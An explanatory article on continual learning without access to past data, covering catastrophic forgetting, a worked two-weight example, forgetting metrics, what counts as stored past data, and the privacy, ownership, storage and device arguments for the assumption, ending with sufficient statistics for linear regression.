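# Continual learning without access to past data

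## Learning tasks in sequence, and what it means to have no past data

In continual learning, a machine learning model trains on data that arrive in stages. The distribution of the data shifts from one stage to the next, and the model should learn what is new without losing what it learned before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. Most research adds the condition that the data from earlier stages are gone by the time the model trains on a new one, which papers usually phrase as "no access to past data". Authors give legal, practical and economic reasons for this condition. Judging those reasons requires knowing what the condition forbids, which the literature defines more loosely than the phrase suggests.

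Here, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A neural network is a model with anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of weights, arranged in layers. A loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Only the examples used to compute the loss influence how the weights change.

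In continual learning, the examples arrive as a sequence of datasets D₁, D₂ and so on, one per task. A task is one segment of the sequence, treated as having its own distribution (some papers say environment, domain or experience). Lᵢ(θ) is the expected loss on task i of a model with weights θ. After task t, the aim is to make the sum L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₜ(θ) small, but while training on task t the learner can read only Dₜ. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in this form and points out that the learner cannot compute the quantity it has to minimise, because all the terms but one need data it lacks. Joint training, or training on the data of all tasks together, minimises the sum directly. It is the usual reference for measuring what sequential learning loses, and *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) notes that the field often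 treats the performance of joint training as an upper bound.

### How the problem came to light

From the start, researchers expected new learning to interfere with old learning, but only a little. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered every one correctly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 trials. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*,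 found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually, and the effect in networks is called catastrophic forgetting because of this contrast.

Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

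### A model with two weights

The effect occurs even in a model small enough to work through by hand. The model's output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the loss is ½(error)², and both weights start at zero. Each task has one example. Task A has input (1, 1) and target 2, and task B has input (1, 0) and target 0.

On A the output is θ₁ + θ₂, so the two weights have the same gradient at every step and rise together until they sum to 2. Training ends at (1, 1), with zero loss on A. On B, x₂ is zero, so the output is θ₁ alone, and gradient descent lowers θ₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves θ₂ at 1. The weights end at (0, 1), with zero loss on B. The output on A is now 1 instead of 2, for a loss of 0.5.

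The weights (0, 2) give 2 on A and 0 on B, and joint training finds them, so the tasks do not conflict. To get there from (1, 1), the learner would have had to raise θ₂ to 2 while lowering θ₁ to 0. But B's data contain no information about A, and the loss on B is zero at (0, 1), at (0, 2) and at (0, −50). Once θ₁ reaches 0, more steps on B change nothing, and if an optimiser did happen to move θ₂, nothing in B's data would make it stop at 2.

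Li and colleagues call the inability to evaluate old losses the root cause of catastrophic forgetting, though the example suggests a slightly different wording. Training on B changed θ₁ and so moved the weights away from the solution for A. A learner that had stored A's example would do just as badly if it trained on B alone. Without A's data, the learner can't notice the damage and correct it.

Much of the theory also concerns linear models of this sort. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyzes this exact procedure, in which plain gradient descent fits a linear model to convergence on one task after another, with nothing done to prevent forgetting. It also constructs task sequences on which forgetting is as bad as possible. Such results carry over to neural networks only in a special regime where the network behaves almost linearly in its weights,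 so they are only a rough guide to deep learning in general.

### Measuring what was lost and what was learned

Most measures start from a grid of test results, where a(t, j) is the accuracy on task j after training through task t. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) gives a common definition of forgetting: the drop in accuracy on a task from just after learning it, a(j, j), to the end of training, averaged over every task except the last. Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, measures the drop from the model's best accuracy on the task at any point before the end. The two usually agree, but not always. If accuracy on a task is 80% just after training, 85% one task later and 78% at the end, the first definition gives 2 points of forgetting and Cheng's gives 7.

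A low forgetting score is easy to get, because a model with frozen weights forgets nothing. Evaluation therefore also needs accuracy on the new task, a(t, t), which some papers call learning accuracy. Compared with a baseline model's accuracy, it measures plasticity, the ability to learn the current task. Average accuracy can hide the difference between forgetting and a lack of plasticity. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and a completely rigid model that scores the reverse. Both have the same average accuracy. Li and colleagues report average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence, as well as the mean of the averages taken after each task. A method can score well on the second measure and still have low average accuracy at the end.

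Accuracy can also exaggerate forgetting. The early studies counted an answer as forgotten if any output node strayed more than 0.5 from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring instead how long the network took to relearn the old material. Relearning was often very quick, though French adds that later work found forgetting that could not be reversed so quickly. A network can also fail the 0.5 criterion while keeping most of what it learned. The two-weight model's loss on A was 2 before any training and is 0.5 after B, so it fails the criterion even though three quarters of the improvement survived.

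What the model has to do at test time matters as much as the formula. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three settings and illustrate them with Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

- In task-incremental learning the model receives the task's identity along with the test input. It has only to choose between, say, 0 and 1, or between 2 and 3.
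- In domain-incremental learning the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when every task asks whether the digit is even or odd. The model gets no task identity.
- In class-incremental learning new classes arrive over time and the model must choose among all ten digits.

Losing past data affects these settings very differently. If task identity is given, one can train a separate network for each task and forget nothing, but the networks then share nothing between tasks. In the class-incremental setting, the model has to tell a 1 from a 2 even though no training set contained both. Bagus and colleagues describe a class-incremental problem with disjoint classes and abrupt, known boundaries as the field's default scenario.

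### The condition as a limit on carried state

Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning for Robotics*, describe a continual learning algorithm as a map. Its inputs are the old model, the new training set, an external memory and a task label. Its outputs are a new model and a new memory. Put the model and the memory together and call them the carried state, S: everything the learner may take from one task to the next. Leaving the label aside, each round of learning then has the form

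Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

where U is the update rule. Whatever the learner can use about earlier tasks has to come through Sₜ₋₁.

This equation alone does not rule out access to past data, since the carried state S could be a folder containing every past example. The hidden-data assumption, which states "no access to past data" exactly, requires that the update on task t depend on earlier data only through S, and that S contain no earlier example or anything from which the learner could recover one. An example can be recovered more or less completely, and most of the hard cases below arise for this reason.

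Authors differ on what "without access to past data" rules out. Cheng gives the strictest definition, under which the learner has only the previous weights and the current data, and methods that store old examples "partially violate" the constraint. Van de Ven and colleagues deny the network free access to other tasks' data but allow a memory buffer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe past data as "inaccessible or available only in a restricted form", which covers nearly everything short of joint training. Lesort and colleagues require the memory to hold far fewer examples than the learner has seen, and list storing no raw data as an ideal. A reader who sees the phrase in an abstract can't tell which definition applies.

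It helps to lay out the possibilities in order.

| Carried state | What it would hold after task A in the example | What the learner could do with it on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | (1, 1) | Start from them |
| Summary statistics | An importance value for each weight, or averages of inputs and targets | Resist changes to important weights, or aim to keep the averages right |
| Frozen model copies | A second (1, 1) that training leaves alone | Query the old model on any input to hand |
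| A generator | A procedure that outputs inputs like (1, 1) | Train on artificial examples, with the old model supplying targets |
| A small buffer | A few of A's real examples with their targets | Mix them into training, which is called replay |
| Everything | All of A's data | Joint training |

The order runs from the least to the most direct contact with old examples, but storage size does not follow the same order. A copy of a network with one million 32-bit weights takes 4 megabytes, enough room for about 1,300 uncompressed colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Li and colleagues found that comparisons in the literature often ignored such memory use, and their library converts stored images, features, model copies and extra parameters into a single budget in megabytes. A fixed buffer also holds fewer examples per task as tasks accumulate. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via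 Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) divides a fixed number of stored examples equally among tasks, so a budget of 2,000 allows 200 examples per task over 10 tasks and 20 over 100.

The steps are also not perfectly separate. A weights-only learner can copy its weights at the start of task t and consult the copy until the task ends. This uses working memory but carries nothing extra from one task to the next, whereas keeping copies of still older models does. Importance values also add to what is carried, because the learner has to compute them from the old data while it still can and then keep them along with the weights. Taken literally, the weights-only definition excludes these values, but Cheng credits elastic weight consolidation, a method that relies on them, with meeting the constraint.

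### Hard cases

*AHC* (2026) presents a method for object detection on microcontrollers. It is a good test of the definition because its problem statement rules out any access to the data of previous tasks but allows a replay memory, typically under 100 kilobytes, of "compressed feature exemplars". A feature vector is the list of activations that one example produces in an inner layer of the network. Li and colleagues credit storing these vectors instead of images with a smaller footprint and better privacy, but say it loses fine detail. Each vector is still a record of one past example, and how much of the original it reveals depends on the layer and the compression. The two-weight model has no inner layer, so the input is its own feature vector and storing "features" would mean storing the data. Methods of this type are exemplar-free in the narrow sense that they keep no raw examples, but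 for comparison they are much closer to methods that keep a small buffer than to methods that keep only weights.

Storing a class average instead of examples protects individual images only if the class is large. The mean vector of a class of 500 images describes the class but reveals very little about any one image, whereas the mean of a class with one member is that member, as it would be for task A. Some methods store both averages and examples. iCaRL, a well-known class-incremental method from 2017, replays stored images and classifies using class prototypes. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to argue that the form of the memory changes both the computation and what one is measuring.

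A generator is a model trained to produce artificial examples that resemble the old ones. If it has learned the general look of the old data, it carries a summary. If it has memorised its training set and reproduces pictures from it, it acts as a buffer of stored examples, and a method built on it has past data even if it is described as having none. Ordinary weights can also hold past data, since a network that can reproduce passages of its training text has carried those passages forward. Whether a method has past data therefore depends on what the carried state can reproduce, not on what kind of object it contains.

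Sometimes an old task comes back. Bagus and colleagues list "tasks are not revisited" among the conventions of the default scenario, and Lesort and colleagues define a separate scenario in which the same task recurs. Revisiting a task doesn't break the rule against using past data, because when A appears a second time its data are current, but it can change the result greatly. Training on A again takes the two-weight model from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and training on B again takes it to (0, 1.5), where the loss on A is 0.125 instead of 0.5. Every further round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (0, 2) even though the learner never holds both examples at once. The environment supplies old data again, as a buffer would, so a method tested on such a sequence may need very little protection against forgetting.

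A model may have already learned from similar data before the first task begins. If the two-weight model starts at (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), training on A and then B doesn't change the weights, so nothing is forgotten. French describes an early version of this effect: McRae and Hetherington found that in highly structured domains, pretraining on a random sample eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning. The hidden-data assumption still holds if the learner can't access the pretraining data again, but the forgetting score now depends on how far the starting weights had already solved the problem. Lesort and colleagues recommend counting pretraining as a task already learned and reporting any overlap with later tasks. This is easy for a standard image dataset but often impossible for a language model.

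Classical continual learning assumes that a model's abilities are stored mainly in its weights, but Hou and colleagues point out that many recent systems built on language models also keep notes, records of past sessions or libraries of skills outside the network. All of these are carried state. If the notes include verbatim records of earlier work, the system has kept past data, even if the model's weights have not changed since release.

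### Restrictions that travel with it

Three other limits often appear in the same papers and are easy to confuse with hidden data.

Under single-pass learning, often called online learning, the model encounters each example once. The hidden-data assumption doesn't require this. In the common offline version the learner may go through Dₜ fifty times, so long as it leaves D₁ to Dₜ₋₁ alone. A single-pass learner can forget the beginning of a task before it reaches the end, a problem that Li and colleagues call intra-task forgetting. Conversely, a learner could read each new example once and keep a generous store of old ones. (Streaming, in the usage van de Ven and colleagues describe, is different again: examples arrive singly.)

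Limited computation is the restriction most often confused with missing data. Bagus and colleagues observe that, without constraints, the obvious answer to any continual learning problem would be to store every sample and retrain whenever a decision is due. The time and memory this takes grow at least in proportion to the number of samples. A company with all its old data on disk and no budget for retraining is short of computation. It can still sample the data, check old losses, and choose what to rehearse. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) treats limited computation as the source of the field's central trade-off, because an agent with unlimited resources could retain all past information and stay adaptive. This holds only if the agent is allowed to keep past data. Once A's example is gone, no amount of gradient descent on B will move θ₂ in the two-weight learner. The paper also argues that,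 under realistic limits, it may be better to forget old data that no longer predict the future, a point that is easy to miss when the problem is framed as one of hidden data.

Lacking task labels, which are information about the data, is a separate restriction from lacking past data. A learner may have no labels at test time, no labels in training, or no signal that the distribution has changed. Bagus and colleagues arrange these cases as levels of autonomy, from full labels throughout to none. The two restrictions interact in practice because many methods copy the model or refresh the buffer at a task boundary. Without a signal that marks the boundary, these methods have no set time to save.

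### Where the boundaries fall

So far, "past data" has meant the data of earlier tasks, but this definition leaves out that someone had to decide where one task stops and the next begins. If we treat A and B as a single task with two examples, gradient descent ends at (0, 2) and nothing is lost. If we put a boundary between them, it ends at (0, 1), even though the examples and the learner are the same.

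Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, build their account of the field around this observation. They write the outcome of a continual learning experiment as

outcome = f(stream, cut, access; agent)

The stream is the sequence of data in the order it arrived. The cut is the division of the stream into tasks. Access covers the history available to the learner, along with any task labels and boundaries it receives. The agent is the learner in its current state, which depends on its starting point and on the stream and access rules up to then. Having no past data is one setting of access. Its effect depends on the stream, the cut and the agent, so a comparison of two methods under this setting is fair only if those three also match.

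To show that the way training is divided into tasks matters, they trained a small "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network whose weights drifted along a fixed path. They divided the same path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, keeping the total number of training examples at 10,000 and the number of gradient steps constant. With more tasks, the student ended with higher error on stretches of the path unlike the final task and lower error on stretches that resembled it, including some from much earlier. Running the path backwards reversed the pattern, and shuffling the tasks removed any link between a stretch's position and how well the student retained it.

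This toy experiment shows that a forgetting score depends partly on where the task boundaries are drawn. It used five random initialisations and no method for preventing forgetting, and finer divisions change both how similar the tasks are to each other and how much changes within each task at once. Korte and colleagues also cite Jhajj and Lin (2025), who measured about 9.8 percentage points more forgetting when they divided a knowledge graph by type of relation than when they divided it at random.

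Part of the dependence on task boundaries comes from how forgetting is scored. Korte and colleagues predict that if the update rule ignores the boundaries, moving them won't change the loss on each example, but it can still change the forgetting score, because the formula averages over tasks. The boundaries also affect training itself. With replay, they help decide which examples enter and leave the buffer, and in the usual offline arrangement they decide how much of the data the learner can read at one time. Researchers have run Split-CIFAR-100, a benchmark made from 100 classes of small photographs, with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task. Papers describe both extremes as learning without access to past data, but the learner can read half the classes at a time when there are 50 per task (one boundary) and only 2% when there are 2 per task (49 boundaries).

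## Why past data are assumed to be unavailable

When researchers split CIFAR-100 into tasks, the old images stay on the disk, but the training program doesn't read them. The unavailability of past data is then a rule of the experiment. Defenders of the rule argue that past data are also unavailable in hospitals, factories and small devices, or that the rule is worth imposing for its own sake. It matters whether each argument rules out keeping even a few hundred old examples, because replay, which trains on stored examples again, can work with a small store.

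In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) measured how common the rule is by examining 77 papers from four major conferences of 2022 and 2023, chosen by title words such as "continual" and "forgetting". All but three limited how many samples a method could store, and most stored no raw samples. The three exceptions dealt with reinforcement learning, training under a fixed computing budget, and document retrieval. More than half of the 77 papers never mentioned how much computation their methods needed. In 2025, Li and colleagues still called very limited access to past data the "core constraint" of continual learning.

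A search by title finds people who use the field's vocabulary, so it probably misses engineers who update a model every month but describe the work as maintenance. According to Verwimp and colleagues, the usual industrial practice in 2023 was to retrain from scratch on old and new data together, which requires that the old data still be available.

### Records that may not leave the building

Privacy is the most serious reason for assuming that past data are unavailable. The law or the terms of a patient's consent may restrict who can hold a record, where, and for how long. For example, hospital A might train a model to outline heart chambers in ultrasound scans, then pass it to hospital B, which continues training it on scans of its own patients. If A's scans may not leave A, B cannot compute the model's loss on them.

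Two recent studies work on this medical task. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) trains on three datasets in turn. It reports joint training only as a reference, because joint training keeps all historical data available and so is not "strict" continual learning. *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) doesn't let its methods revisit complete earlier datasets, and it gives those that use replay a fixed memory. Both studies let some methods store real scans from earlier datasets. That is sensible when storage is limited, but it wouldn't satisfy hospital A. If the scans may not leave the building, storing even 50 of them elsewhere breaks the rule.

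Hospital A still has its data, however. If B returns the model, A can test it on its own patients and report the accuracy. B's staff could then learn of damage they could not detect themselves, but not which weights to repair. A could also train the model again and send it back. In the two-weight example, alternating between tasks halved the remaining error each round, and the hospitals could do the same without sharing scans. The hospital argument holds fully only if the sites have no continuing relationship or A has had to destroy its records.

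### Deleting the files and keeping the model

Privacy duties can also require an organisation to delete data it once held lawfully. The usual argument is that a method that needs no past data lets the organisation delete the data after training and still update the model later. This assumes that deleting the files also removes the information from the trained model.

Verwimp and colleagues conclude that deleting data from a training set does not by itself resolve privacy or copyright concerns, citing work by Haim and colleagues (2022) that reconstructed training data from trained neural networks. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues go further in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), arguing that merely blocking access to old data cannot meet any reasonable privacy requirement.

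Some methods use what a network retains about its training data. One is ReCL, which MCML, a machine learning research centre in Munich, describes as treating the trained model as its own memory buffer. Its developers tested it on three public image datasets and a public industrial one, then on machining data at the engineering company Bosch, and found large gains on all of them. If usable substitutes for old training examples can be recovered from a network, deleting the originals removes less information than it seems to. How much less depends on the network and on how closely the recovered examples match real ones. Recovering examples from some models doesn't prove that a particular hospital's model would reveal a particular patient, and only a test of that model would show whether it does.

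Past data may also become unavailable because a person asks for their data to be erased. Verwimp and colleagues point to the right to be forgotten in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016. They also cite a 2022 legal analysis by Zeyu Zhao for the possibility that the only way to comply with an order to remove data is to retrain the model from scratch. Regulators and courts decide whether the duty to erase data applies to trained weights, but the consequences can be worked out in advance for either case.

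Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients' records and one patient asks for erasure. If the duty to erase covers only stored records, the hospital deletes that patient's record and may keep the other 9,999, so the request gives it no reason to withhold all past data from the model. If the duty also covers what the model learned, the reliable remedy is to retrain without that patient, which requires the other 9,999 records. A hospital that deleted all the records after training would have to withdraw the model or rely on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

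*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) tries to handle deletion requests while tasks are still arriving. In its longer experiment, a model learned 20 tasks of five classes each and received deletion requests after tasks 5, 10 and 15. The experiment used settings carried over from a shorter sequence, and the method deleted well but was less accurate than baselines that used replay. Its default version also uses past images when it deletes, so the paper warns against calling it fully replay-free. The paper adds that good results on individual requests do not replace a privacy audit.

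Privacy can therefore justify barring the learner from reading past data, but this does not guarantee that the resulting model is private. Prabhu and colleagues recommend studying privacy-constrained continual learning as a separate problem, with its own definition and benchmarks. Such a benchmark would have to measure how much an attacker could extract from the state the learner carries forward, which standard accuracy and forgetting scores do not measure.

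### Data held by someone else

A company may receive a trained model from a supplier who keeps the training data as a trade secret, or from a partner who has since left the project. In such cases, the data can be unavailable even if they are few and contain no personal information.

*When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) studies a case of this sort, in which a new site joins a cross-silo federation after the collaboration has gone offline. In such a federation, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper's example is ultrasonic metal welding, which manufacturers use for batteries and electronics. The data consist of 270 welding cycles, each described by 252 numbers and belonging to one of nine classes that combine tool condition and surface condition. Three of the classes arrive later, and the experiments cover all seven combinations of one,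 two or three of them.

At 32 bits per number, the whole dataset would take about 270 kilobytes. Anyone could store it and retrain on it in moments, so neither storage nor computation explains why a new site would lack it. Ownership is therefore a clearer justification than most for assuming that past data are unavailable. The evidence on how well the methods work is weaker, because the test set holds only 36 records from the old classes, and one record changes old-class accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The paper draws no conclusions from smaller differences.

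Data owners rarely refuse to share everything, though. An owner who won't hand over records may still agree to share class averages or run a test on request. The same paper presents its configurations as options, organized by what a deployment may release. The hidden-data assumption describes the case in which the owner releases no examples, though negotiating with the owner might yield more. Language models with undisclosed training data are the largest current example of this case, and the person adapting one usually has no one to negotiate with.

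### What storage costs

Many papers justify small buffers by the cost of memory, but prices don't support this for ordinary datasets on ordinary servers. At 2023 prices, Verwimp and colleagues put the cost of storing ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, at 66 cents a month, and the cost of training a model on it at $500. One training run therefore costs as much as 63 years of storage, a gap wide enough that later price changes are unlikely to close it.

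Storing past data was once far more expensive. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that storing a large photo collection would have cost about $920,000 in 1997, $1,250 in 2007 and $83 in 2017. In 2023, running a standard replay method on the same collection cost over $2,000. The first studies of catastrophic forgetting appeared in 1989 and 1990, when most laboratories could not afford to store a large archive.

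Exemplar-free methods do not necessarily save space either. *Learning with Unlearning* lists how much several of them had to store on CIFAR-100, using a network of about 45 megabytes. Elastic weight consolidation stored 134 megabytes, and synaptic intelligence, a related method that also scores weights by their importance, stored 313. All 50,000 training photographs take 154 megabytes uncompressed, so keeping the network and every photograph would take over 100 megabytes less than synaptic intelligence. This is partly because CIFAR's pictures are tiny. Full-size photographs would take more space than these methods, though they would still be cheap to store at 2023 prices.

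### A learner that keeps everything

Prabhu and colleagues tested a learner that may store the whole stream but has little computation. Their method, Adaptive Continual Memory, uses nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new image by finding the most similar image in memory and copying that image's label.

Comparing raw pixels would work badly, so the method first passes each image through a network trained beforehand on ImageNet-1K. A small added network, fitted on a portion of the data set aside for tuning, reduces the output to 256 numbers. After that, neither network changes. For every image in the stream, the learner takes these steps:

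1. It computes the image's 256 features.
2. It searches the memory for the stored feature vector closest to them.
3. It predicts the label attached to that vector.
4. It receives the correct label.
5. It adds the new features and the correct label to the memory.

To keep the search fast as the memory grows, the method follows links between similar entries instead of comparing each new image with every stored one. This search is approximate, and its time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of entries. With 40 million entries, it took about 5 milliseconds on a 16-core processor, while classifying one image with a common deep network took about 10 milliseconds on the same kind of machine.

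In the two-weight example, this kind of memory contains the input (1, 1) with target 2 and the input (1, 0) with target 0 after tasks A and B. Given (1, 1) again, it returns 2 however many tasks have passed, a property Prabhu and colleagues call consistency. Given (1, 0.4), it returns 0 because (1, 0) is the nearer neighbour, whereas the jointly trained weights (0, 2) give 0.8. The memory's output for a new input therefore depends on how similarity is measured.

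The researchers ran the method on two streams of photographs in order of upload. One had 39 million images in 712 classes. The other came from a set of 580,000 pictures of landmarks in 10,788 classes, of which about 430,000 remained for continual learning after the researchers set aside data for testing and tuning. The method beat existing methods on both streams at retention, measured as accuracy on earlier parts of the stream after training, and its accuracy stayed nearly flat over the 39 million images. It also adapted better than existing methods, predicting the label of the next image more accurately.

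The rival methods also had unlimited storage, so they could draw on every past image. They trained deep networks by gradient descent with replay or importance penalties, with computation limited to the equivalent of one training pass over the larger stream. Their results did not differ significantly from earlier ones obtained with a limit of 40,000 stored images, which supports the view that computation was the real constraint. Access to past data was also not enough on its own. Adaptive Continual Memory did well because it used stored examples without changing any weights, so new learning could not overwrite old learning.

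Good features alone don't explain the result. On the landmarks stream, Prabhu and colleagues also trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, on the same features. Nearest-neighbour search was much more accurate than either and nearly a hundred times faster.

Fixed features limit the method's accuracy. If the pretrained network gives two kinds of object nearly identical features, storing more examples of each will barely help. Improving the network would mean recomputing the features of every stored example, and doing that regularly would make the total computation grow with the square of the stream's length. It would also require the original photographs, but the memory holds only features, which take about 40 gigabytes for 39 million images, or roughly $10 a year at the cloud price the paper used. Prabhu and colleagues accept that their method does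 not suit small devices, robots that must carry their own storage, or fields without good pretrained features.

### Streams that outgrow the archive

Factories are a better example of storage limits. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studies models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance, across 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations enter production while older ones continue, so the model has to learn the new configurations without getting worse on the older ones. This is domain-incremental learning. Feuerriegel argues that keeping all the sensor data and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible because the machines generate too much data.

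The study combines continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under unfavourable conditions. It compares this approach with plain fine-tuning, domain-adaptation methods, online learning and separate models for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines. This is strong practical evidence for a company that has already decided not to keep all its data, since the comparison covers the obvious alternatives and measures maintenance costs as well as accuracy. The 40% reduction doesn't measure how much is lost by discarding the data. Estimating that would require a comparison with joint training on the full five years of data.

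Whether a stream is too large to keep depends on what the sensors record. A vibration sensor that takes 50,000 two-byte readings a second produces 8.6 gigabytes a day, or about 3.2 terabytes a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the rate Prabhu and colleagues used, a plant with 1,000 such sensors would pay about $63,000 a month for each year of history it kept. A power meter read every 15 minutes adds only about 140 kilobytes a year, and a thousand such meters with 20 weather variables each would add less than 3 gigabytes. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026), which tests six continual learning methods on real power data, still counts avoiding large historical stores among their benefits.

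Even when a stream is too large to archive completely, some of it can be kept. The plant with the vibration sensors could keep a random 1% of its readings for about $630 a month. Bosch must have kept some data from old configurations to measure performance on them, and Feuerriegel claims only that historical data cannot be "fully" retained. Sen, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things*, also consider it unsustainable to store industrial sensor streams forever, so they replay a selection of the data.

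### Small devices

A device may have to learn on the spot because it has no reliable connection or because its owner doesn't want the data to leave the house. It then faces a hard limit on memory. Verwimp and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner that, as MIT Technology Review reported in 2022, sent images of people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling and training. Learning on the device would avoid this. But while the robot adapts to one living room, it must keep its ability to recognise objects and avoid collisions, which it could hardly relearn there.

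Here the past data are the manufacturer's original training set, which the manufacturer still has. The training set is on a server and the owner's images are in the house, so neither party can train on both. But if memory and licences allow, the manufacturer could ship a small sample of the training set with each robot.

Small devices still have tight limits on computation and energy. *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) presents a hardware platform for devices that receive sensor data one sample at a time and lack the resources for ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a deep network. The platform reached higher accuracy than quantized latent replay, which stores compressed features of old examples, with 3.8 times fewer learning steps and 22 times less computation for learning. The main savings were in computation, and the replay method it outperformed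 does keep a buffer on a small device. The object detector described earlier for microcontrollers also keeps one, in a space that would hold about 32 uncompressed CIFAR images. On very small hardware, however, moving data in and out of memory can use up to 99% of the energy budget, according to a 2022 estimate cited by Verwimp and colleagues. A device can therefore have enough memory to store a buffer but too little energy to read it often.

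### Animals and clean tests

Animals learn throughout their lives without stored sensory recordings to retrain on. If brains can do this, a learning system should be able to as well, and forbidding access to past data forces researchers to find out how. This is a reasonable motivation but a weak argument for having no past examples at all, because, as Sen and colleagues note, replay occurs in the brain too. Animals also keep meeting the same places and problems, which helps them just as revisiting tasks helps a learning system. And engineers can store data on a server, so they need not accept an animal's limits.

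The last reason for the assumption is experimental control, which matters whether or not past data would be available in practice. To test whether a learning rule preserves knowledge, an experimenter has to prevent the learner from relearning it, and banning stored examples stops the learner from doing so from a buffer. GDumb, a method that Prabhu and two colleagues published in 2020, trained only on the examples it had stored and still did well on the benchmarks of the time. A learner with a buffer can therefore score well on such a benchmark while retaining nothing from the rest of the stream.

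This argument does not depend on the price of storage, so it holds even when disks are cheap. But it requires the experimenter to control everything else in the carried state, such as model copies. The second cardiac study addresses the corresponding problem for replay by giving every method the same memory capacity and the same number of replayed examples per step. A clean test shows only what a method can do without past examples, and whether someone should use the method depends on whether they really lack those examples.

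### Sorting the arguments

The computation needed for retraining is often listed with these reasons, though it doesn't make past data inaccessible. Chavan (2023), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Industrial Continual Learning Scenarios*, argues that retraining from scratch on an ever larger dataset makes training times compound. If 25 equal batches of data arrive one after another, retraining on everything after each arrival means processing 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 batches, compared with 25 for training on new data alone. A learner that keeps all its past data and, from the second batch on, mixes an equal amount of it into each new batch would process 49. Samuel and Ahmed (2025), in *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems*, also cite the computation needed for retraining as motivation, and in their tests replay performed nearly as well as full retraining.

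| Reason given | Access it justifies | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Records may not leave a site, or the holder must destroy them | None | The carried state must not reveal the records either |
| Another party owns the data | None, unless the owner agrees | The owner may release averages or run tests |
| A clean test of retention | None, by choice | The rest of the carried state must be comparable |
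| The stream is too large | Limited | A sample is usually affordable |
| The device is small | Limited | The buffer may have to be tiny and rarely read |
| Animals learn this way | Limited at most | Brains replay, and old situations recur |
| Storage is expensive | Full, for ordinary datasets on servers | Very large streams and small devices |
| Retraining is expensive | Full, with a limit on computation | The learner can sample from a complete archive |

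The limits in a paper's experiments should match its reason for assuming that past data are unavailable. If the reason is a hospital's duty of confidentiality, the experiments should not allow a method to keep a buffer of patient scans. If the reason is the amount of computation that retraining requires, the experiments should limit computation but not storage.

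## How much must be remembered to lose nothing

A hospital that must destroy its old scans can first compute something from them to carry forward. With the right carried state, later training could produce exactly the same model as joint training on the old and new scans, so destroying the old ones would not reduce accuracy. That state is small for some models and about as large as the data for others.

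### Sums that replace the examples

The easiest case is linear regression. The model's output is θᵀx, each input multiplied by its weight and added up, and the loss on a dataset is the sum of ½(θᵀx − y)² over its examples, where y is the target. Multiplying out the square gives

½θᵀGθ − θᵀb + ½c

Here G is the sum of xxᵀ over the examples, a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the sum of xᵢxⱼ. The vector b is the sum of xy, and c is the sum of y². The loss depends on the examples only through these sums, so they are enough to compute the old loss at any weights. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Training needs only G and b, because the gradient is Gθ − b. When a new task arrives, the learner adds the new task's sums to the old ones.

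In the two-weight example, task A has input (1, 1) and target 2, so the learner stores G = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and b = (2, 2). Task B has input (1, 0) and target 0, which adds 1 to the top left entry of G, giving G = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and leaves b unchanged. The total loss is lowest where Gθ = b, which means 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. The solution is (0, 2), which joint training also finds. The learner that carried only its weights ended at (0, 1).

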